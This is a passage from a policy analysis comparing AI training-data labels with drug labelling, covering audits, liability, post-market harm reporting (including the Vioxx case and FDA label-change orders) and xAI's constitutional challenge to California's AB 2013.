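Audits would be more credible if the regulator picked the auditor, as the AI Office now can under Article 75a, because the auditor wouldn't risk losing a client by reporting bad news. Choosing companies at random would help with cost, since the possibility of an audit gives companies a reason to keep honest records even if most are never audited. For a melanoma detector or a CV-screening tool, a competent auditor could probably compare the label with the data in a week or two. For a language model, an auditor could sample the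 training data and confirm the main sources, but couldn't rule out small amounts of other material.

### Liability and purchasing

Another substitute is to let companies write what they like and punish false statements. American authorities can already do this to some extent. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, acted against IntelliVision, a maker of facial-recognition software. The company had claimed that its software had no racial or gender bias and had been trained on millions of faces. According to the FTC, IntelliVision had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. The settlement barred the company from making unsupported claims of this kind but included no fine.

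The FTC could bring that case because "millions of faces" is a number that can be checked against the records. It would have had far more trouble with "a large and diverse collection of images". Liability therefore works best alongside a rule that forces companies to be specific. If the law requires the percentage of women in the data, a developer whose data is 34% women has to report that figure or write something false. If the law accepts a general description, a careful lawyer can remove every claim that might lead to a fine, which protects the company but makes the label less useful to everyone else.

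AI Now makes the related argument that documentation companies are required to keep gives investigators something to work from after a failure, even if no official read it at the time. This is true, but it helps future customers more than those already harmed.

The strongest deterrent has come from cases involving public money. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, a maker of health-record software, paid $155 million to settle a US Department of Justice case. To win federal certification, its software had to look up any drug code. The department alleged that the company had instead written into the software the 16 codes it knew the test would use. Doctors then collected federal incentive payments for using the certified software, so the government could sue under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against federal programmes. A technician working for New York City had spotted the problems, and the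 act gave him a share of the settlement. The company denied wrongdoing.

The software had passed certification, which reflects poorly on certification by checklist. But the case also shows that a voluntary scheme can carry serious penalties when federal payments depend on it. Medicare could require vendors to supply and sign a specific data label before it pays for care involving their AI tools. A false figure on the label might then expose the vendor to the same kind of claim, and an employee who knew the truth would have a financial reason to come forward.

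Buyers can also use purchasing conditions to make a company produce evidence it doesn't have, which audits and liability can't do. If a vendor discloses on the label that nobody has tested the tool on people over 75, an auditor can confirm that the label is accurate, and a court can't punish the vendor for admitting it. A large buyer can refuse the tool for lack of information, just as the FDA can refuse a drug. The highest scorers in the 2025 transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which suggests that customers with lawyers and purchasing departments do get answers. Companies with less to hide may also find it easier to sell to such customers.

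The limits depend on who the buyer is. A hospital system that buys a sepsis model wants it to detect sepsis, so its interests are fairly close to the patient's. An employer that buys a CV-screening tool wants to fill vacancies quickly, and may not much mind that the tool misses good applicants over 50 as long as it finds enough good ones under 50. The vendor has little reason to measure how often the tool misses good older applicants unless anti-discrimination law or a public contract gives the employer a reason to ask.

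## Correcting a label after harm is reported

Even a label that inspectors have checked against the evidence contains only what people knew when the company wrote it. Trials before approval usually involve a few thousand patients for a limited time. A side effect that affects one patient in 20,000, or takes two years to develop, will probably be discovered only after the drug is on sale. American law therefore has separate rules for finding such effects and adding them to the label.

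### From a sick patient to a signal

The eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires a drug company to review every report of harm, from any country, whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it. If the harm is both serious and unexpected, the company must tell the FDA within 15 calendar days. Serious harm includes death, a stay in hospital, lasting disability and birth defects. The company submits its other reports every quarter for three years after approval, then once a year.

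A harm is "unexpected" if it isn't on the current label. If the label mentions only hepatitis, the death of liver tissue counts as unexpected because it is more severe. The label therefore also determines which reports are urgent. A data label that gave specific error rates could do the same for AI, but if a melanoma detector's label warned only that "performance may vary", nobody could tell which failures were new.

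Each report gives the patient's age, sex and weight, the dose, the dates, any other medicines and the lot number. It also records whether the problem went away when the patient stopped the drug and came back when they restarted it, which is some of the best evidence about cause from a single case. A company that doesn't keep records and file reports can lose its approval. Filing a report isn't an admission that the drug caused the harm, which removes one reason for not filing.

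American doctors and patients are mostly not required to report drug reactions, and few do. Pkhakadze (2026), in *Gap in Safety Detection*, estimates that voluntary systems capture 5–10% of serious reactions. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. The reports are also a skewed sample, because people report more after a newspaper story or when lawyers advertise for clients.

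In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* reports that it replaced separate databases for drugs, vaccines and animal products. The FDA said the old systems had created "blind spots". Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that companies' reporting duties stayed the same. The new database therefore makes reports easier to search but does not add events that went unreported.

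Analysts look for patterns in these reports by comparing proportions. Suppose the database holds 2,000 reports about a new sleeping pill, and 40 of them (2%) mention liver failure. Among a million reports about other drugs, 5,000 (0.5%) mention it. Dividing 2% by 0.5% gives a proportional reporting ratio of 4. The calculation doesn't require the number of people who took the pill, which the reports don't contain. But it can't show how common liver failure is among those people, and a scare in the press could produce the same ratio. A high ratio is a signal, meaning a reason to read the 40 reports and look for better evidence. The FDA posts potential signals from the database on a page called *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*.

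### Vioxx, 1999 to 2004

A drug company that learns of a new danger can warn people before the FDA reviews the wording. Under eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, it can add or strengthen a warning, or make a dosing instruction safer, as soon as the FDA receives its application for the change. According to FDA (2008), the company can do this only if the information is newly acquired and there is sufficient evidence that the drug causes the harm. It must get approval before weakening a warning, and generally before changing the label's Highlights section.

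Vioxx showed what could happen when a company didn't use this power promptly. The FDA approved the painkiller in May 1999, after about 5,000 patients had taken it in trials without an increase in heart attacks, according to the agency's Senate testimony in November 2004. David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, disputed this at the same hearing, testifying that a Merck study done before approval had found nearly seven times the risk of a heart attack, even at a low dose (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*, 2004).

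The larger warning came from VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, in which heart attacks were five times as common on Vioxx as on an older painkiller, naproxen. A senator's statement at the hearing, published by GovInfo, gives the dates. Merck finished the trial in March 2000 and sent the results to the FDA in June. An advisory committee discussed the findings in February 2001, and the label changed on 11 April 2002, 22 months after the FDA received the results.

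Part of the delay came from a scientific dispute. VIGOR had no placebo group, because patients with rheumatoid arthritis couldn't go without pain relief, so the result could mean that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck argued for the second explanation, and the FDA couldn't end the argument. The Pink Sheet's *FDA Authority To Require Rx Label Changes Would Be "Helpful," Kweder Says* reports that Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told a Senate committee that the agency had no power to dictate a label and that the Vioxx wording had taken over a year to negotiate. The new text went into the sections on trials, precautions, interactions and dosage, but not the "Warnings" section.

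In September 2004 a trial in patients at risk of colon polyps, this time comparing the drug with a placebo, showed more heart attacks and strokes among those who had taken the drug for 18 months. Merck announced the drug's withdrawal on 30 September. By then 20 million people had taken it, according to the Center for Progressive Reform (2005), an advocacy group. Graham estimated that it had given between 88,000 and 139,000 Americans a heart attack or stroke. The estimate is rough because nobody could tell which patients would have had one anyway.

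Individual reports were poorly suited to revealing the painkiller's heart attack risk. Older people with arthritis often have heart attacks, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to suspect the drug. Trials revealed the risk because they had a comparison group.

### The power to order a change

Section 505(o)(4) of the drug statute, which Congress added in 2007, lets the FDA require a new warning and sets a timetable for the change. The FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2013) explains the steps.

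| Step | Time allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA sends a letter with its proposed wording | | 0 |
| The company submits new text or argues that no change is needed | 30 days | 30 |
| The two sides discuss it | 30 days, unless the FDA extends the period | 60 |
| The FDA approves the text or orders its own | 15 days | 75 |
| The company files the ordered text, unless it appeals within 5 days | 15 days | 90 |

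If the FDA had been able to send such a letter straight after the committee met in February 2001, the new Vioxx text would have been due by about June, even with a 30-day extension, ten months before it appeared. However, the timetable starts only when the FDA sends the letter, and the agency has no deadline for deciding whether the evidence is good enough.

The FDA seldom has to order a company to change a drug's label. FDA's *Safety Labeling Change Orders* lists 70 orders between July 2008 and March 2026, only six of them since the start of 2018. About three-quarters went to makers of generic drugs. Companies usually agree to a change without an order, presumably because they know the FDA could issue one. In July 2025, for example, the agency used its safety labeling change process to require new warnings on opioid painkillers, according to DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe*.

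Since 2018 the law has also covered drugs that work less well than expected, if the failure creates a serious risk. FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025), a draft revision of the guidance, gives the example of a cancer drug that may not work in one subgroup of patients, even though it worked in the trial population as a whole. A melanoma detector that fails on dark skin would be a close parallel.

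It is unclear how much the 2007 law has sped up the system. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) compared 560 drugs approved before or after the law took effect and found no significant difference in the time to the first major safety action. But among drugs with such an action in their first five years, the median time fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. The study measured time from approval, so a long wait could mean a slow regulator or a danger that took years to appear.

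Drug safety problems are often discovered after approval. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) covers the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of nearly 12 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one new boxed warning, safety communication or withdrawal for safety reasons. The first came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Such events were about twice as frequent among drugs that the FDA approved close to its review deadline, and also among those it approved on preliminary evidence through its accelerated route.

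Counting ordinary warnings gives a higher figure. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 36 later had a safety action, usually a new warning, after a median of 2.2 years. If drug labels change this often after the FDA has reviewed large trials, an AI label that never changes probably means that nobody is looking for harms.

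### Who answers for an outdated label

Companies also update labels because patients can sue them. In 2000 Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, went to a clinic with a migraine and received an injection of Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth. The drug entered an artery, she developed gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The label warned against injecting the drug into an artery but didn't forbid the riskier injection method the clinic used. Levine sued Wyeth, and a jury put her damages at $7.4 million.

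In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Wyeth could be liable under state law for a label the FDA had approved. Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for approval, and it had known of at least 20 earlier amputations. A brand-name company therefore remains responsible for its label after approval, unless it can show clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning.

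Two years later the Court reached the opposite result for generic drugs, which fill about nine in ten American prescriptions. Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy had taken generic metoclopramide, a stomach drug, for years and developed a severe movement disorder. They argued that the label should have carried a stronger warning. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court held by five votes to four that they couldn't sue the generic makers over the label. Federal rules require a generic's label to match the brand's, so the makers could ask the FDA for a better warning but couldn't add one themselves. The majority acknowledged that the difference between the two cases made little sense from the women's point of view.

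FDA (2013) proposed letting generic makers strengthen warnings on the same terms as brand-name companies, but withdrew the proposal in 2018. In 2017, California's Supreme Court allowed patients harmed by a generic to sue the brand-name company that controlled the label's wording. Most American courts have refused to allow such suits.

A company that builds a hiring tool on another firm's language model can write whatever warnings it likes, but it doesn't know what is in the model. A generic drug maker also depends on another company for its documentation, but it knows exactly what is in the tablet and can't change the label. American law excuses the generic maker for this lack of control. Under the EU AI Act, the tool's builder will be responsible for the finished tool, as Punzi and colleagues explain, so it needs information from the model's developer that it may not get. European law gives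 it no similar excuse for lacking that information.

Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that changes a general-purpose model enough by training it further becomes a model provider itself, but it has to document only its change and the data it added. If a fault in the original data later causes harm, the company can still do little more than warn its customers about the symptom. A liability rule like California's would at least give the original developer a reason to keep its documentation accurate for downstream companies.

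### When the product changes too

The Ambien tablet stayed the same while its label changed because the rule that lets companies strengthen warnings also restricts changes to the drug. Companies must assess every manufacturing change before selling the result. A change with substantial potential to affect safety or effectiveness needs FDA approval first, and this generally includes altering an inactive ingredient. A moderate change usually needs 30 days' notice. Companies can report a minor change, such as using less of a colouring, in their annual report. These controls keep a report of harm from 2005 relevant to a tablet sold in 2025.

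AI developers outside medicine face few comparable limits, and they often have good reasons to change a model. If a melanoma detector misses cancers on dark skin, adding a warning is a poor substitute for retraining it on better images. But retraining makes the old test results unreliable and may create new faults. Downing and colleagues found that the first major safety event typically came more than four years after approval. If a developer replaces a model every six months, no version will build up four years of evidence, so the label has to rely more on testing each version and less on reports of harm.

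The FDA can authorise changes to a medical device in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will carry out and test each one, and what could go wrong. The plan for a melanoma detector might allow retraining on new photographs if the new version finds at least as many melanomas as the old one in every skin-type group. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer doesn't have to apply again to release a version that passes the tests. A change outside the plan, such as use on children, may need a new application. The FDA can also require the plan to include updated labelling and a notice to users if the device stops working as intended.

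Drug companies have a similar arrangement for manufacturing changes, with tests that the FDA agrees to in advance. Both arrangements depend on a regulator that must approve the product and can therefore negotiate the plan. Under the EU AI Act, providers of systems that keep learning can also plan changes in advance without triggering a new assessment. But the provider of a hiring tool assesses its own tool, so in effect it approves its own plan.

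The continuously updated label that Gerke proposes covers the current version, but a clinic that hasn't installed the update needs the label for the version it is running. The developer would have to keep old labels available by version number. The version number would serve the same purpose as the lot number in a drug report.

### Tracing a failure to the data

In one respect, AI failures are easier to investigate than drug reactions. A doctor would rarely restart a drug that had harmed a patient just to see whether the reaction returned, but a clinic can repeatedly retest the detector on the photograph it misread, varying the lighting or skin tone to see when the answer changes.

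Such tests show what the model does, but not why. The training data may have had too few images of dark skin, or a student may have labelled some of them wrongly. The clinic may have used a different camera or set the alert threshold too high. To test whether the data was the cause, the developer could retrain the model on different data and compare the results, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they changed the target of their cost model. That is practical for a melanoma detector, but for a large language model it could cost many millions of dollars. The AI Now Institute notes that traceability remains underexplored in AI, and that the systems for tracking changes in ordinary software required significant investment.

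Drug law requires a company to add a warning about a significant hazard "as soon as there is reasonable evidence of a causal association", even without a full explanation. An AI developer could likewise warn that its detector misses more melanomas on dark skin before anyone knows why.

The lines about training data would often stay the same, though. If the label states that 6% of the images show dark skin, a missed melanoma doesn't make that figure false. The developer would need to correct the label if it recounted and found 2%, or learned that a supplier's "dermatologist-reviewed" images had been reviewed by students. Audits, lawsuits and former employees seem more likely to reveal such errors than reports from clinics. Harm reports therefore mainly help correct the warnings and performance figures, though they can also give someone a reason to check the data section.

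### Reporting AI incidents

The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report once it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for the most widespread or disruptive incidents. In practice the duty begins with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in medical devices.

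The rules for high-risk AI are in some ways stronger than the American drug system. Organisations that use high-risk AI must tell the provider when they identify a serious incident, whereas American doctors generally choose whether to report. The provider must also investigate and correct the problem. But the threshold for reporting is higher for AI providers than for drug companies. A drug company must report serious, unexpected harm even if it doubts that its drug was responsible, while an AI provider must report only if it finds at least a reasonable likelihood that its system was involved. A provider that doesn't investigate thoroughly may therefore miss evidence that would require it to report.

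California's AB 2013 has no reporting channel. Developers must update their data summary when they release a new version that materially changes what the system does or how well it performs, including through retraining. A drug label has to change when someone learns something new about the same product, but under AB 2013, learning that a dataset was badly skewed doesn't by itself trigger an update. Another California law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. That law covers dangers such as catastrophic misuse and loss of control, so it wouldn't apply to an unfair hiring tool.

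Medical devices have had compulsory reporting for decades, but the results for AI are discouraging. Boris Babic and colleagues examined the FDA's reports on roughly 950 AI devices in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), and concluded that the system was not sufficient to assess their safety and effectiveness. A handful of devices accounted for nearly all the reports. The reporting form was designed for events such as a broken part or an injured patient, so it is poorly suited to a model that gradually becomes less accurate because a hospital's patients have changed.

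### What it would take

Suppose a melanoma detector clears a mole, and the patient returns fourteen months later with advanced cancer. Several things would have to happen for that case to change the detector's label.

1. The patient's record must show that software read the photograph, and which version. Otherwise the doctor may treat the case as bad luck.
2. The clinic needs a duty to report the case, and protection from having the report treated as an admission of fault.
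3. Somebody has to pool reports from many clinics, because two missed cancers at each of ten clinics may look normal to all of them.
4. The developer has to provide the number of photographs the software has read, ideally by skin type. This is easier than for drugs, because software can log every use, but clinics would have to record skin type.
5. An independent tester has to check the suspected fault on photographs that the developer didn't choose.
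6. The developer must be free to add a warning at once, and an authority must be able to order one by a fixed date if the developer refuses.
7. Every clinic running that version has to receive the change. Software can show the new warning the next time someone logs in, whereas old printed drug leaflets can stay in circulation for months.

Most of this would be feasible for medical devices, where the FDA already has authority over manufacturers. For a CV-screening tool, the process fails at the first step because a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved and can't see who else it rejected. As with heart attacks on Vioxx, the harm is visible only when groups are compared. Employers would therefore have to count how many men, women and older applicants the tool shortlisted and send the figures to the vendor every few months, whether or not anyone had complained.

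If the tool runs on another company's language model, that company should receive the figures too, because it may be the only one able to see that tools from several vendors are failing in the same way. The EU already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, but those reports would help the other vendors only if someone passed the warning on to them.

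## Whether a government can make developers publish

A duty to pass on warnings does little if a company can lawfully refuse to publish them. In the United States, companies can raise two constitutional objections to a public data label. They can argue that the facts on it are trade secrets, so the government must pay for them, and that the First Amendment protects a company's right to stay silent. xAI has raised both objections against California's AB 2013, and a federal appeals court heard the case in November 2026.

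### Trade secrets and the terms of a licence

The Fifth Amendment lets a government take private property for public use only if it pays "just compensation". The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property under this clause. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental studies, which it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. A 1978 law let the agency publish such studies and use them when considering competitors' applications. The Court held that whether this amounted to taking Monsanto's property depended on when the company had submitted the data.

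| Date submitted | What the law promised at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No guarantee of secrecy | No taking |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for data marked as a trade secret | Possibly a taking, and Monsanto could claim compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | The agency could publish | No taking |

After September 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell. The Court required only that the terms have a rational connection to a legitimate government interest. Even for the middle period, the Court didn't stop the agency from publishing, because Monsanto could seek compensation afterwards.

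In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), by contrast, the federal appeals court in Boston blocked a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report the additives in each brand of cigarette in order of weight. The state could publish the lists if it found that doing so could reduce health risks. The lead opinion weighed three factors that courts take from the 1978 case *Penn Central*: the economic damage to the owner, the character of the government's action, and whether the owner had invested with a reasonable expectation of keeping the property. The companies had guarded their recipes for decades, and publication would have made the brands much easier to copy, while Massachusetts could show only that publication might improve health.

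Massachusetts had relied on *Monsanto*, arguing that a tobacco company that disliked the terms could stop selling there. The lead opinion rejected this argument because the state gave the companies only permission to keep selling a lawful product in return. The Supreme Court later reasoned similarly in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), where the government had demanded part of farmers' raisin crop as a condition of selling the rest. It distinguished *Monsanto* on the ground that raisins, unlike the products in that case, are not "dangerous pesticides."

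Compelled disclosure is therefore easier to defend against a takings claim when a product needs approval before sale. A drug company that submits its trials gets permission to sell and, for a new active ingredient, usually five years of protection from generic competitors that would rely on its data. California offers xAI no licence and no protection from rivals. An AI medical device that needs FDA authorisation is clearly comparable to a pesticide in this respect, but it is unclear whether the same is true of a chatbot that anyone may sell.

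A government can offer developers something in return for publishing without barring anyone from the market. Vendors that supplied ONC's 31 facts, for example, could sell to hospitals that needed certified software. A Medicare rule that required a data label would work the same way.

Governments have also won without any exchange of this kind. In *Corn Products Refining Co. v. Eddy* (1919), the Supreme Court let Kansas require a syrup maker to print the percentage of each ingredient on the tin. It held that a seller has no constitutional right to withhold "fair information of what it is that is being sold". The case is old, but it is one of the closest Supreme Court precedents for a data label. It is hard to decide how much a label can disclose before it reveals how to make the product.

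### What the FDA publishes and what it keeps secret

The FDA decides what to publish by type of information. Before approval, it generally won't confirm that an application exists unless the company has announced it. After approval, it publishes the label and, within 48 hours, a summary of its reviewers' conclusions. For a drug with a new active ingredient, it must post the main review documents within 30 days, with trade secrets removed. These files are often hundreds of pages long and include the reviewers' doubts as well as their conclusions. The figures that Schwartz and Woloshin found missing from Lunesta's label came from such a review.

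FDA regulations keep manufacturing methods, quality-control procedures, exact formulas and sales volumes confidential unless the company has already disclosed them. Federal law also makes it a crime for officials to reveal a trade secret they learned from an application. The agency defines a trade secret narrowly, as something directly related to the process of making the product. A trial result doesn't meet that definition, though other rules can protect confidential commercial information.

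This supports having AI developers publish facts about sources and people but show manufacturing details only to a regulator, as described earlier.

Secrecy does harm even with a strong regulator. For decades the FDA didn't publish the letters explaining why it had turned down a drug. In a 2015 study, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the agency compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. The press releases covered 14% of the FDA's statements. Seven letters reported higher death rates among treated patients, and only one of the matching press releases mentioned the higher death rate. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 past letters.

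### Compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them, and it covers companies and statements of fact. How much a government must prove to defend such a law depends on which test the court applies.

| Test | Where courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most compelled speech outside commerce | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it |
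| *Central Hudson* | Mainly limits on truthful advertising | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures about goods and services | A reasonable connection to the government's interest, and no unjustified or undue burden |

*Central Hudson* (1980) concerned a New York ban on advertisements that encouraged people to use more electricity. The Supreme Court accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest but struck down the ban, because it also covered advertisements for efficient appliances.

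Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device. His advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add that fact. The Court reasoned that advertising has legal protection mainly because it informs customers, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding facts from them.

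Courts disagree about how far this easier test extends. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a Supreme Court case about drug prices, argues that it covers only corrections to misleading advertisements. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has applied the test more widely. In 2019, for example, it upheld a Berkeley rule requiring shops to give customers a notice about radio waves from mobile phones.

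Most drug-label requirements would probably be constitutional under either view. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down notices that California required in pregnancy clinics, but said it wasn't questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products. Even xAI concedes in a footnote that health and safety warnings may qualify for the easier test because of their history.

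A court can still block a warning if the science behind it is in dispute. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit blocked California's cancer warning for products containing the weedkiller glyphosate, because most regulators had not found that it causes cancer. Premarket approval helps here too, since FDA staff have reviewed the evidence for a boxed warning by the time the agency requires it. An AI authority that had never seen a developer's tests could safely require the line "Women 34%", but it would have more trouble defending "This tool may discriminate against women".

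### xAI's case against California

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013's first deadline. The complaint described the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In January the company asked a federal judge to block enforcement while the case continued.

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three claims: that the law takes its trade secrets without payment, that it compels speech, and that it is too vague to follow. The best part of the trade-secret claim is an example from legal data. Every developer knows to collect judgments from court websites, but one that also uses a less obvious source, or assembles its own collection of legal briefs, may build a better legal model. If it has to name that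 source, rivals can go and get the same material. xAI's lawyers argue that the size of the datasets and the methods of cleaning them are valuable for the same reason. They add that employees sign confidentiality agreements and can reach only the datasets they need.

xAI also relies on timing. It began developing models in the spring of 2023, the bill appeared in January 2024, and the law covers systems released since January 2022. Early models might therefore resemble the data from *Monsanto*'s middle period. However, in 1972 Congress had specifically promised secrecy to pesticide companies, and xAI can point only to general trade-secret law. The argument is also much weaker for any model that xAI began after Governor Newsom signed the bill in September 2024.

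xAI calls the law an outright seizure as well as an excessive regulation. The first theory would spare it the *Penn Central* balancing test, but Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of nobody who has won such a claim over trade secrets. Hattingh doubts that the law reaches any secret at all, since a developer can disclose that it filters its data without explaining how. He also thinks California can defend disclosure as a condition of doing business in the state, though less easily for old models, because a company can't go back and decide not to release them.

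As part of the speech claim, xAI argues that customers want to know how well a model performs, and that they learn little about that from a list of inputs. Epic's sepsis model supports this argument, but the cost algorithm shows that one line about data can reveal something that a test result doesn't show. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), AI researchers warned in a brief to the appeals court that undisclosed data can hide benchmark contamination, which happens when a model has already seen the test questions in training. A buyer who can't rule that out can't fully trust the scores that xAI would rather publish.

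xAI complains that the requirement is vague because it can't tell whether a "high-level summary" means 100 words or 100 pages. Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* reports that the day before the ruling, xAI also accused the state of failing to tell the court properly whether it planned any enforcement.

### The March ruling

Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. xAI hadn't shown that the law would affect any trade secrets, Weld (2026) reports in *XAI Fails To Block California's Disclosure Law*.

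The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* quotes the speech ruling at length. Bernal found that the disclosures were probably commercial speech, because they inform people who are deciding whether to use a product. For instance, someone with a medical question might want to know whether a developer had trained a model on medical data before relying on its answer. xAI had argued that California really wanted to influence the output of the company's models, but the judge found nothing in the statute to support this.

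The judge then chose *Central Hudson*, the stricter of the two commercial speech tests. He wrote that he might be inclined to regard the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but that the Supreme Court had seldom used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, but that evidence might later show that they were of limited use or that the law required more than necessary. He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning on this claim, but not the likelihood that an injunction requires.

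On vagueness, he observed that xAI had easily used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint. The list of topics also made "high-level summary" clearer than the phrase would be on its own.

The "distinct possibility" remark makes the evidence on whether people use labels legally important. If the case goes to trial under *Central Hudson*, xAI could cite ONC's claim that it found no sign that anyone opened the source attributes. California could cite Boyd's study, in which engineers noticed problems sooner when they had a datasheet. Neither piece of evidence is about consumers choosing a chatbot. AB 2013 would be easier to defend as a way to help users find bias if its twelve topics covered the people in the data.

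### The appeal

xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. It wants strict scrutiny, on the ground that commercial speech is only speech that does no more than propose a transaction. A web page about training data doesn't offer to sell anything.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit, filed a brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups in support of California. It points out that xAI trimmed its main quotation, in which the Supreme Court wrote that commercial speech is "usually" defined that way. The group also argues that a company's wish to stay silent can't settle the matter, because no drug manufacturer has a financial reason to publish harmful interactions either. It notes that xAI's lawyers compared training data to ingredients at the February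 hearing, while arguing that the data was secret. Ingredient lists are a standard example of a disclosure the government can legally require.

MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports that California's brief calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" that helps people choose between models. According to Popular AI, the state's lawyers argue that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI still hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. xAI replied in September that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect.

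California also has support from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends speakers against the government. The institute argued for a relaxed test when a law requires accurate information about a commercial product, and thought xAI hadn't shown an undue burden (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

Three Ninth Circuit judges heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. xAI had raised the same question in its Supreme Court brief, arguing that if customers' interest in knowing something is enough, a state could make Hermès explain who gets to buy a Birkin bag or make Coca-Cola publish its formula.

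Drug labels suggest a fairly good answer to Forrest's question. Each heading helps a prescriber make a decision about treatment, and a heading that served only curiosity would be hard to justify. By that standard, requiring developers to disclose the period a dataset covers is easy to defend, while requiring them to disclose whether it contains trademarks is harder, at least as information for users. That information might still matter to a business worried about being sued.

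Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. Whatever the court decides about the injunction, Bernal would still have to rule on the underlying claims, which he has paused during the appeal.

### Oregon's drug-price law and the wider stakes

The Ninth Circuit's most relevant precedent is *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), which upheld an Oregon law on drug prices. The law requires manufacturers to explain certain prices to a state agency, which publishes the information unless it is a trade secret. The agency can still release a trade secret if the public interest requires it. The court treated the reports as commercial speech and rejected the takings claim partly because drug companies work in a "highly regulated" industry and should expect to disclose information.

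AI was not highly regulated in 2023, which helps xAI's argument about its older models. But each disclosure law that survives a legal challenge makes it harder for the next developer to claim it didn't expect to have to disclose. Hattingh therefore sees a chance now to set expectations before companies have built their plans around secrecy.

If the judges apply strict scrutiny and strike down AB 2013, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Sokhansanj (2026) likewise thinks xAI's argument would threaten financial, environmental and health disclosures, in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. A ruling for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would do less damage, because a legislature could fix the law by protecting secrets or defining its terms.

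The Ninth Circuit recently let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The rules it allowed cover emissions a company can measure for itself. On a data label, counts of a developer's own data would be similar, while an account of the data behind another company's model would be closer to indirect emissions.

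### What the developers published

OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing. Sokhansanj describes both summaries as high-level and general, especially OpenAI's. The reports Anthropic publishes with its Claude models list broad categories of data much like OpenAI's: public web pages, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, data from users who agreed to share it, and synthetic data.

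xAI posted a summary as well. In a footnote to its motion, xAI calls it a limited disclosure that reveals no trade secrets, made as a precaution in case the law survives. It names much the same groups as xAI's own model cards from 2025, which the company had published before the law required anything.

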